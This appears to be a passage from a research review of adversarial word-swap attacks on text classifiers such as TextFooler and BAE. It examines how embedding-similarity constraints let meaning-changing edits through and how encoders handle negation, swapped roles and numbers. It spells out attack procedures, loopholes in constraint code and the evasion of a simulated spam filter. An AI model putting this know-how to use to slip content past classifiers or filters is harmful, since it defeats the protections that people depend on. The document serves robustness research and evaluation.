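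4. If any surviving candidate changes the model's label, it picks the one whose text is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word.

In one published example, a negative review called a film's characters "totally estranged from reality" and its situations "contrived". TextFooler changed "totally" to "fully", "contrived" to "engineered", and "situations" to "circumstances". An LSTM classifier then labeled the review positive, though any reader would still see it as negative.

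The attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier on single-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On SNLI, the inference dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The accuracy of InferSent, used here as a classifier rather than to compare meanings, fell from 84.3% to 3.5%.

### What a threshold of 0.5 means

Jin and colleagues never state the value of ε. The developers of TextAttack, the software library for attacks on text, worked it out from the released code. They found a threshold of 0.5, and also found that the code forgot to divide the angle between the embeddings by π. Its rule was therefore

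1 − θ ≥ 0.5

with θ in radians. This allows an angle of at most half a radian, which is 28.6 degrees, or a cosine of at least 0.878.

With the division by π, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees. The paper describes the measure as a plain cosine, for which 0.5 would mean 60 degrees. Omitting the division thus made the constraint much stricter than the number suggests. The developers also found that the code set the minimum cosine between the old and new word to 0.5, not 0.7 as in the paper.

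*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word and uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the gap. The paper gives a minimum USE cosine of 0.8, which is 36.9 degrees. But BAE's code builds on TextFooler's, so if it inherited the missing π, the real limit was 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. TextAttack correctly converts this limit to 0.936 on the angular scale, but its recipe then applies 0.936 to the plain cosine, which allows 20.6 degrees. Running BAE through TextAttack therefore probably tests a looser constraint than the original code had.

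The table converts the limits of six attacks into angles. Most of the limits come from a list in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022). BERT-Attack and CLARE also use language models to propose words, A2T is designed for training, and TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Minimum cosine | Largest angle | Text compared |
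|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (TextAttack version) | 0.2 | 78.5° | Whole text |
| CLARE | 0.7 | 45.6° | 15 words |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 28.6° | 15 words |
| A2T | 0.9 | 25.8° | 15 words |
| BAE (TextAttack version) | 0.936 | 20.6° | 15 words |
| TFAdjusted | 0.98 | 11.5° | 15 words |

The angles are not fully comparable because the encoders differ. A2T uses a small BERT model trained on similarity ratings, while most of the others use USE.

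None of these papers derives a threshold from the task. TextAttack's notes on BERT-Attack give a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for long film reviews and 0 to 0.2 for MultiNLI, and add that the USE score is "not a golden metric". The library uses 0.2 on every dataset for this attack, because a real attacker could not work out the right value from training data. Its documentation lists 0.8 as the general default. Other papers use a cut-off only to describe their results. For example, *TextBugger* (2018), which presents an attack that can misspell words as well as replace them, reports that almost 90% of the altered texts kept a similarity of 0.9 in one test, and treats this as a sign that they stayed useful.

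Most of these attacks compare only a window of 15 words, the changed word and seven on either side. This makes sense because a single swap barely changes the embedding of a long text, but it creates a problem for short texts. TextAttack's *sentence encoder* module has an option that gives any text shorter than the window a perfect score, and the recipes for TextFooler and BAE both turn it on. One of BAE's creators told TextAttack's developers that the original BAE used a threshold of 0.1 for such texts, which meant "almost always accepting the new text". They also said that most of BAE's settings came from TextFooler.

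If TextFooler's own code had the same exemption, most of its attacks on inference data skipped the similarity check, because the sentences it altered averaged 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI. This would explain why, when Jin and colleagues removed the similarity constraint, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on film reviews but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They suggest that USE is less sensitive to meaning in short sentences. But they report an average similarity of 0.45 for the SNLI attacks, which corresponds to an angle of more than 28.6 degrees whether the score is a cosine, 1 − θ or 1 − θ/π. A constraint that applied to these texts would have rejected many of them.

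### How small steps add up

Step 3 of TextFooler has another loophole. The pseudocode compares each candidate text with the current version, which already contains the earlier swaps, and uses the original only for the final choice in step 4. In the paper's prose, however, Jin and colleagues describe comparing each candidate with the original. TextAttack follows the pseudocode, while Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original. BAE's developers confirmed that their code compares with the text just before each change.

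If each check compares the text only with the version before the latest swap, the permitted angles can add up. The table shows how far the embedding can move from the original when every swap turns it by the full 28.6 degrees. The last column assumes that each swap turns the embedding in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones, so the cosines multiply.

| Swaps | Angle if all turn the same way | Cosine in that case | Cosine if the directions are unrelated |
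|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6° | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 57.3° | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 85.9° | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 143.2° | −0.80 | 0.52 |

TextFooler changed about three words in a typical film-review sentence. The same-direction column shows a worst case that real sentences are unlikely to reach, but three swaps in unrelated directions can still lower the cosine to 0.68, far below the nominal 0.878.

Morris and colleagues print a review changed by seven swaps under TextFooler's settings. The original praised an actor's cast for "beautifully articulated portrayals", which became "terribly jointed portrayals", and the "poetic flights" of the dialogue became a "rhymed flight". The classifier's prediction changed to negative, which is hard to call a mistake given the new wording.

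According to Chiang and Lee, TFAdjusted compares the text with the original at every step. That closes most of this loophole, but the window still covers only 15 words. A 215-word review, the average length in the IMDB dataset, has room for 14 windows that don't overlap, and an attack can lower the similarity to the minimum in each one separately.

### What people make of the accepted texts

Jin and colleagues asked human judges to rate each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) compared with its original. The average scores were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

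Morris and colleagues thought this was the wrong question, because people may call two texts similar just for sharing most of their words. They highlighted the changes and asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". GeneticAttack, an older attack that evolves a population of altered texts without a sentence encoder to check them, averaged 2.70.

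On the film reviews alone, TextFooler scored 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The same attack had scored 0.91 on the same dataset with the other question. The target models and judges also differed, but the question's wording probably accounts for much of the gap. The later wording is closer to the purpose of a semantics constraint.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people 100 individual word swaps from each of four attacks, each in a short stretch of text. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

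| Attack | Average rating (1 to 7) | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS (synonyms from a dictionary, no similarity constraint) | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE came last although it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks. It takes its replacement words from BERT, which predicts words that fit the context. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who introduced BAE, note that for "the food was good" BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good". The similarity check was supposed to remove such words.

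Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole attacks were valid. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was, and treated the swaps as independent. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of valid swaps, the estimate is

valid share = p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it makes one swap, 6% if it makes two and 1.4% if it makes three. Overall, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's were valid, and concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

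This is a demanding standard, because an adversarial example only needs the right answer to stay the same, and the sentiment of a text can stay the same even when much of its meaning changes. Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original reviews with successful attacks from three datasets and asked people for the sentiment of each. People gave the right label for 90% to 96% of the originals and the original label for 79% to 83% of TextFooler's versions. BERT had misclassified all of those versions, so many of its errors were probably real. But with only two labels, some of the agreement must come from lucky guesses on texts that no longer made sense.

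So the two findings are compatible. Most of the altered texts fail as paraphrases, but the classifier still genuinely misclassifies a large share of them. A success rate based on a similarity constraint cannot separate these errors from the rest.

### Why bad swaps get through

Chiang and Lee traced the problem to the lists of candidate replacements. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories from the AG News dataset, generated 30 candidates for each with three common methods, and sorted the candidates using WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense. The table shows the average number of candidates of each type.

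| Method | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word blanked out | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best method offers a proper synonym for only about one word in five. The table may undercount acceptable substitutes, because WordNet does not list them all and nobody checked the last column by hand. But the suggestions for "team" in a story about a space race included "appliance", "chore" and "Pc", which illustrate the kind of words in that column.

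Taking candidates from WordNet does not solve the problem. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but not in "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 swaps by PWWS, which uses WordNet this way, 75.4% used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word and 20.2% used one for the right sense.

Because the candidate substitutes are so poor, the quality of the attacks depends almost entirely on the constraints that filter them. Chiang and Lee tested the sentence-similarity check by replacing between one and ten words in the news stories, using a single type of substitute each time. They compared 15-word windows with USE. Antonyms lowered the cosine about as much as synonyms did, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word stayed as close to the original as synonyms for the right sense. Even with random common words as substitutes, the average cosine was roughly 0.80 or higher. The ranges for the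 different types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

If an embedding were a plain average of perpendicular word vectors, replacing one word in a 15-word window with an unrelated one would leave a cosine of 14/15, or roughly 0.933. That is above TextFooler's limit of 0.878 but just below the 0.936 limit in TextAttack's BAE. To reach 0.98, the old and new words would need a cosine of at least 0.7. USE is more complicated than an average, but this estimate suggests that TextFooler's limit allows about one unrelated word per window.

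In a regression across their datasets and target models, Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in average USE similarity for classification and 97% for inference. They present this as evidence that both numbers are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also means that the average similarity added little information beyond the share of changed words.

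The check on individual words is better at catching antonyms, because the word vectors it uses were adjusted to push antonyms apart. A threshold on the cosine between the two words separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.63 at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones.

### Tightening the constraints

Morris and colleagues then used human judgments to choose thresholds. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum word cosine of 0.9. Using that minimum, they generated texts at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and found that people on average agreed that the texts kept their meaning at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler, so any difference in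 success comes from the constraints.

Its texts averaged 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp reviews and 4.18 on the short film reviews, compared with 3.41, 3.05 and 3.37 for TextFooler. The next table gives attack success rates against BERT in percent. Each of the last three columns gives the rate after Morris and colleagues removed one of TFAdjusted's three constraints.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No sentence check | No word check | No grammar check |
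|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 87.1 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 22.9 | 74.6 | 5.8 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 31.2 | 69.8 | 9.0 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 44.4 | 82.7 | 15.4 |

One could argue from the first column that BERT is extremely fragile and from the second that it is fairly robust. The classifier and the search are the same in both, and only the definition of an acceptable text differs.

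Most of the reduction in successful attacks comes from the word check. On IMDB, a sentence threshold of 0.98 without the word check stopped fewer attacks than TextFooler's original, much looser pair of constraints. Without the sentence check, though, attack success rates were roughly three to four times as high.

Differences between constraints can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat GeneticAttack on SNLI, by 95.8% to 70.0%. Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints and tested them on film reviews. GeneticAttack's search came out ahead, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, but it needed over 40 times as many queries to the target model. Tightening the constraints lowered both figures by about 80 points, far more than the few points that separated the two searches.

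Hauser and colleagues found the same sensitivity with a much milder rule. When they required a cosine of at least 0.5 between the old and new word, success rates on AG News fell from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack, from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE.

Neither 0.9 nor 0.98 reliably separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. Hauser and colleagues object that a minimum of 0.98 rejects swaps that people judged valid. A minimum can also let through unacceptable texts, because an average rating of 4 allows individual texts to be rated well below 4. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 for a version of BERT trained on inference pairs and similarity ratings, but Chiang and Lee list it as a threshold for USE, whose scores may not be comparable.

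A stricter threshold also changes which edits an attack finds. Other forms of the same word get the highest similarity scores, so TFAdjusted tends to pick them. In one news story it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The grammar checker should have caught this, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. The attack can therefore meet its constraints with ungrammatical edits that neither check rejects. People may well agree that "marketed" preserves the meaning here, so the higher ratings are probably real, but they come partly from edits that amount to typing errors.

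### The case for keeping the filter

Despite these faults, there are good reasons to use a similarity constraint, and the strongest is cost. TextFooler sent BERT an average of 1,134 queries for each IMDB review. About 215 of those were used to rank the words, so it tried roughly 900 altered texts. Morris and colleagues paid people six cents per answer and collected ten answers per text. At that price, having people check every candidate for a single review would cost about $550, and a test on 1,000 reviews would cost over half a million dollars. An encoder can score the candidates in seconds or minutes and, unlike people, gives the same pair the same score every time.

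In the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected, swaps with higher USE scores were clearly more likely to be valid. This does not contradict Chiang and Lee, who held the number of swaps fixed and compared types of substitute, because a score can be useful over its whole range and still fail to tell an antonym from a synonym.

Examples from Jin and colleagues show that the check can prevent poor word substitutions. In a review comparing a film to a "melrose place" south of the border, TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the check and "mise" when it didn't. For "expressive" faces, it chose "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. Average similarity on film reviews also fell from 0.65 to 0.58 without the check, but this is weaker evidence because USE both filtered the substitutions and scored the results, so we would expect some drop. Morris and colleagues suspect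 that the USE check is why people rated TextFooler above GeneticAttack, though the two attacks differ in other ways.

These arguments justify using the filter during the search, where the alternative is usually no check at all, but they don't justify treating its result as final. An attack produces only one finished text per input, so a study can have people judge a sample of those texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan's results show why human judgment is useful. A version of BAE that inserts words as well as replacing them got higher USE scores than the version that only replaces them, yet people found its texts less natural and recognized the original sentiment less often. Inserting a word leaves all the others in place, which keeps the similarity score high. Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded that their results exposed the shortcomings of USE as a check on meaning.

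### A similarity limit in training

Researchers still use such limits, both to filter finished attacks and to constrain simulated attacks during training. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) train a spam filter against a simulated spammer who alters messages to evade it. Earlier versions of this approach let the spammer change the data freely, which could produce nonsense that no real spammer would send. Benfield and colleagues require the altered embedding to have a cosine similarity of at least δ with the original.

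The motivating example is the message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". A rewording that says the account is in danger has a cosine similarity of 0.992 to it under BERT, while a string of random letters has 0.735. The random letters evade the filter better, so a spammer with no similarity constraint would choose them. A minimum similarity of, say, 0.9 rules them out.

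Benfield and colleagues used one collection of emails and one of product reviews. They trained filters on the earliest 2,000 messages of a collection and tested them on later years, with limits of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Filters trained with a limit performed more consistently than those trained without one. Of the three limits, 0.9 gave the worst typical performance. This fits the range of the scores, since even gibberish gets 0.735, which leaves little room between 0.9 and 1 for all faithful rewordings.

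The limit applies to embeddings, not sentences. The simulated spammer moves a vector, and there may be no message whose embedding is the resulting vector. Optimization is easier when the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Benfield and colleagues state that the region is not convex for any δ between −1 and 1, at least when all entries of the original vector are equal.

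That is true for negative limits but false for positive ones, including all three that they used. Let a be the original vector, scaled to length 1, and let u and v be two permitted vectors, so that u · a ≥ δ‖u‖ and v · a ≥ δ‖v‖. If δ is positive, then

(u + v) · a ≥ δ(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) ≥ δ‖u + v‖

where the last step is the triangle inequality. The sum is therefore permitted too, and so is any positive multiple of a permitted vector, which together make the region a convex cone around a. With a negative δ the last step reverses, and the argument fails. 

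Suppose δ = −0.5 and a = (1, 0). The vectors (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) both have a cosine of −0.45 with a, so they pass, but the point halfway between them, (−0.5, 0), has a cosine of −1 and fails.

The published proof assumes that a permitted vector on the boundary has a negative dot product with the original, so it covers only negative limits. The accompanying figure also uses a negative limit. The error does not invalidate the experiments, since the training method works without assuming convexity. But when δ is positive, the spammer's problem is easier than Benfield and colleagues believed, because the permitted region is convex and so is the spammer's objective under the logistic loss they use.

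A cosine limit has a different weakness here because it restricts only a vector's direction, not its length. If any permitted direction lies on the legitimate side of the filter's boundary, the simulated spammer can always do better by lengthening the vector in that direction, which leaves its cosine with the original unchanged.

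## Whether sentences with similar meanings lie close together

Tightening a threshold does not help if the encoder places sentences with different meanings near each other. The closeness assumption is that sentences with the same meaning have nearby embeddings, and that sentences with nearby embeddings have the same meaning. Either part can hold without the other. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would place all paraphrases together, but also sentences with unrelated meanings. An encoder that gave each distinct sentence a random direction would place almost nothing together except exact copies, so nearby sentences would almost always have the same meaning, but most paraphrases would be far apart.

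The two failures bias a robustness test in opposite directions:

| What goes wrong | Error of the constraint | Attack success rate | Adversarial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase lies far from the original | Rejects a valid attack | Too low | Too low |
| A sentence with another meaning lies near the original | Accepts an invalid attack | Too high | Too high |

Attacks that swap single words, like TextFooler, keep most of the wording, so the embeddings of their texts usually stay close to the original's. The main risk is that a similarity constraint accepts a text whose meaning has changed. When an attack rewrites whole sentences, the constraint is also more likely to reject texts that preserve the meaning.

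A single cosine is weak evidence that an encoder places sentences with similar meanings close together and those with different meanings farther apart, because no fixed value indicates that two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers therefore often test encoders on triplets: an original sentence s, a paraphrase p, and a sentence f that shares most of s's words but has a different meaning. If cos(s, f) is at least as high as cos(s, p), any threshold low enough to accept p also accepts f, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

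### InferSent on negations and swapped roles

Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, built such triplets by rule from image descriptions and news sentences. People then checked the generated sentences for grammar and meaning. This mattered most for synonyms, because a dictionary synonym often does not fit the sentence.

In the negation test, the paraphrase replaces the verb with a synonym, so "talking on the telephone" becomes "chatting on the telephone". The contrasting sentence inserts "not", or removes it if the original already has it. In the role test, the original might be "Lilly loves Imogen". The paraphrase is the passive, "Imogen is loved by Lilly", and the contrasting sentence swaps the two people, "Imogen loves Lilly".

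Two further tests are less clear-cut. One compares a sentence such as "Octel said the purchase was expected" with its inner clause, "The purchase was expected", and with its negation. The other cuts a sentence at some word and swaps the two parts, which usually produces nonsense. The table gives InferSent's average cosine similarity between the original sentence and each altered version.

| Test | Triplets | Sentence that should be closer | Sentence that should be farther | Ordered correctly |
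|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 674 | Synonym: 0.947 | Negation: 0.886 | 91.1% |
| Roles | 445 | Passive: 0.937 | Swapped people: 0.980 | 2.24% |
| Inner clause | 567 | Clause: 0.895 | Negation: 0.951 | 18.5% |
| Word order | 623 | Equivalent sentence: 0.955 | Exchanged halves: 0.943 | 72.9% |

A similarity constraint fails on almost all the role examples. The swap scored higher than the passive in nearly every triplet, so a threshold that admits the passive also admits the swap, even if it is chosen separately for each text. Adversarial gain has the same problem. At these averages, the cosine distance is 0.063 for the passive and 0.020 for the swap. For the same change in output, the gain is therefore about three times as high for the swap, where the change may be correct, as for the passive, where it is probably a mistake.

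InferSent's design helps explain this. A plain average of word vectors is the same for "Lilly loves Imogen" and "Imogen loves Lilly", since both contain the same words, and averaged GloVe vectors ordered none of the role triplets correctly. InferSent's LSTMs take word order into account, but its last step keeps the highest value in each dimension regardless of where in the sentence it occurred. The passive also adds words that can produce new maxima.

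Some of the passives were not full paraphrases. In one published example, "Harley asked Abigail to bake some muffins" becomes "Abigail is asked to bake some muffins", which omits Harley. Part of the distance may therefore reflect lost information, although this passive is still closer in meaning to the original than a sentence in which Abigail does the asking.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided this problem by using complete passives. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with a version that swapped the roles, "The author saved the lawyer". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped version was closer to the original than the passive was. They estimate that this would happen for 95% to 100% of such sentences in BERT and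 for 77% to 91% in Llama 2. About 120 people rated the same kinds of pairs, and they judged the passive to be closer. The four models had learned only to predict words, not to compare sentences, so the result does not carry over directly to modern encoders.

### Why the negation result flatters InferSent

The 91.1% is limited evidence that InferSent can check meaning, because the test suits it unusually well. InferSent was trained on inference pairs, in which contradictions are common and often contain a negation. Zhu and colleagues make this point about InferSent's good results on phrases like "there is no". Many of the test sentences also resemble those in SNLI, which describe photographs.

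The paraphrases were easy too, since they changed only one verb. They represent word-swapping attacks fairly well, but not paraphrases in general. A harder test would be whether a paraphrase that changed more words still lay closer to the original than a negation that kept nearly every word, as in the polar bear example.

Even when a high share of triplets is ordered correctly, one threshold may not work for all texts. In the inner-clause test, negated sentences had an average cosine of 0.951 with the originals, slightly above the 0.947 average for synonyms in the negation test. A threshold of 0.92 would separate the averages for synonyms and negations in the negation test, but a typical negation in the inner-clause test would pass it, as would a typical role swap.

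### Why opposites end up close together

Words used in similar contexts get similar word vectors, so "increase" can end up as close to "decrease" as to "rise". A model seldom has to treat opposites differently from synonyms to fit its training text, because most sentences stay just as fluent when a word is replaced by its opposite.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested how far this applies to language models. In the Pythia models, the cosine between word representations distinguished synonyms from antonyms slightly in the input layer and not at all in later layers. But a simple classifier trained on the same representations recognized antonym pairs even in small models, and almost perfectly in Llama. The vectors therefore contain the difference, but the cosine, which weights every dimension equally, doesn't show it. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025)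 found a little more sensitivity to this difference when the words were in sentences. Antonym swaps produced larger angles than synonym swaps in every model, but the angles were smaller than expected, perhaps because the sentences shared so many words.

Information about who did what may be harder to recover. Denning and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from two sentence representations whether the same person performed the action in both. They varied the grammar so that the classifier couldn't rely on a simple trick, and found little evidence of the information in any part of the representation. They did find it in some of BERT's attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word, but it hardly affected the vector that a cosine would use.

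Sentence embeddings have the same problem with opposites as word embeddings, and a further problem with negation. A sentence and its negation mention the same things, so they share a topic and would fit into many of the same documents. An encoder trained on neighbouring sentences, or on questions and the passages that answer them, is therefore likely to place them close together.

### Related sentences and sentences that mean the same

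Two sentences are related if they are about the same subject, but they have the same meaning only if they also make the same claim about it. A sentence and its negation, or a question and its answer, are therefore closely related but don't have the same meaning. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) note in *Sentence Smith* that it is unclear exactly what people's ratings capture, even in long-established datasets such as SICK and STS.

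The rating scale for semantic textual similarity (STS), as Cao sets it out, mixes the two. On a scale from 0 to 5:

- 0: the sentences are on different topics.
- 1: they are not equivalent but share a topic.
- 2: they are not equivalent but share some details.
- 3: they are roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing.
- 4: they are mostly equivalent, and only unimportant details differ.
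- 5: they are completely equivalent.

A pair of sentences can move up the first two steps of the scale by sharing a topic and details, even if the sentences disagree. The scale also has no score for contradictions, so a rater could defend giving "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" a 1, a 2 or a 3.

Cao measured how close encoders place a sentence and its negation. He used a program to negate one sentence from each pair in the STS benchmark, then used ten encoders to compare the original sentence with its negation and with its partner in the benchmark. The cosine between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1. When people had rated the benchmark pair below 1 on the 0 to 5 similarity scale, the negation was closer than the partner in 99% of cases. The negation was closer in 52% of cases for pairs rated between 3 and 4, and in roughly a quarter for pairs rated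 above 4. The encoders thus placed a negation about as close to the original as a "roughly equivalent" sentence, a rating in the upper half of the scale.

Cao then gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. In the eight newer encoders, the share of paraphrases that scored higher than the negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. But the correlation with human STS ratings fell in all ten encoders, by about one point out of 100. Almost any change to the weights might slightly lower an encoder's score on a test it already does well on, so the drop is only modest evidence that the two goals conflict. Still, an encoder can clearly get better at separating paraphrases from negations without getting a better STS score. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which an encoder trained to treat contradictions as paraphrases still correlated well with the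 ratings.

### What newer encoders have fixed

Recent encoders handle explicit negation much better than older ones when shared wording does not favour the wrong sentence. In SemAntoNeg, one of the benchmarks Cao used, a model must pick the right paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and antonyms, such as "The door is not closed" for "The door is open". Two older sentence encoders averaged 33%, the same as guessing, while eight newer ones averaged 59%. Of three encoders built on large language models, gte-Qwen2-7B reached 82%, but the other two got only 59% and 55%, so starting from a large language model does not guarantee a high score.

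Frias's audit separated wording from meaning more directly by testing faithful and unfaithful variants of each original instruction, in both similar and different words. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful variant gets a higher cosine than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the best two encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90. The test had only ten pairs of each type per task, all labelled by one person, but the result still counts against the common view that embeddings cannot represent negation at all.

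This comparison is also the most relevant to word-swapping attacks, in which every candidate shares most of its words with the original. An AUROC of 0.9 would be useful for ranking those candidates, but a randomly chosen reversal would still score higher than a randomly chosen paraphrase about one time in ten. An attack that tries hundreds of candidates has many chances to find such a reversal.

The largest recent test is by Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*. They altered English sentences and tested whether an encoder put a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. The translation shares few words with either English sentence, so word overlap gives neither much advantage. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over about 200 languages. Guessing gives 50%.

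| Encoder | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 94.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| LaBSE | 89.6 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Average of all 17 encoders | 83.7 | 78.6 | 79.9 |

Negation was the easiest alteration on average, by four or five points. Larger versions of Qwen3-Embedding did better than smaller ones. But the largest, with eight billion parameters, scored lower than several encoders less than a tenth of its size, although Michail and colleagues had instructed it to "represent every detail". The averages include many languages that were rare in the encoders' training data, so they understate the encoders' performance in English or French.

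Much of the apparent progress on negation comes from a change in the test. An earlier test by several of the same researchers had found negation hard for embedding models, whereas the new one found it easy. Yet LaBSE, which dates from 2020, came second in the new test and only sixteenth of 29 in the old one. It was trained to match translations, which is the task the new test requires. The old test used only English, and the altered sentence had the advantage of sharing words with the original.

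### What they have not fixed

The earlier test, *Sentence Smith*, is closer to how a similarity constraint is used. Li and colleagues used a program to turn a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element of the graph, and generated a new sentence from it. They kept the new sentence only if an inference model was at least 90% confident that it contradicted the original. In a sample of 200, two annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of cases. Li and colleagues then counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase.

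| Alteration | Altered sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | 20.8% |
| A detail left out | 10.3% |
| More general word, such as "animal" for "snake" | 8.7% |

The 20.8% for swapped roles is far better than InferSent's near-total failure, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the paraphrases and the swaps came from different procedures.

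The results depended heavily on how much the paraphrases changed the wording. On paraphrases that shared most of their words with the original, LaBSE had a combined score of 0.97, the best of the 29 encoders. On freer paraphrases written by ChatGPT, it scored 0.54. Even the best encoder overall fell from 0.95 to 0.80. An encoder's rank on MTEB, the general benchmark for embeddings, predicted its results only roughly, with a correlation of 0.54. The small model that led MTEB in October 2024 came nineteenth.

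Frias found a more extreme version of the same effect. When the reversals kept the original wording and the faithful rewrites did not, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and never above 0.04. In nearly every comparison, the reversal scored as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite did, although some of these encoders had done well when the wording was matched. The best threshold also moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on whether the texts shared many words or few.

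One possible remedy is to adjust the threshold for word overlap. Frias fitted such a rule on one set of texts and tested it on two others. It scored 0.75 on a set from the same project but only 0.53, close to guessing, on a set written in a separate session without access to the project's texts or code.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness inside language models. It compared paraphrases with sentences that shared many words but meant something else. Shared words caused errors at every depth of the models, and further training on similarity did not remove these errors.

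*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (May 2026) gives an example using SONAR embeddings of a 44-word sentence. Adding "very well" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and adding "not" gives 0.98. If an embedding were just a count of words, the cosines would be about 0.98 and 0.99. SONAR's values are lower but in the same order, so on this sentence the encoder did no better than counting words. SONAR dates from 2023, and one example does not establish how often this happens.

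*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negations with harmless insertions more systematically and found that only some encoders could tell them apart. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) still describes an inserted "not" as the most challenging of its five kinds of altered definition, because the rest of the definition stays the same.

Long texts also remain difficult. When Michail and colleagues altered one sentence in a paragraph, accuracy was 15% to 16% lower than for single sentences, as one would expect if the unchanged sentences dilute the change.

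### Numbers and names

Encoders fail more clearly on numbers than on negation. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An encoder was correct if it placed the right answer closer to the question. Across all number formats, average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and older ones 51%.

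On ordinary whole numbers up to 999, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored highest, at 53.7%. Random guessing on 1,000 questions would reach 52% about one time in ten, and eight of the 13 encoders scored below 52%. The best result in any format was 74.2%, for decimals such as 0.8.

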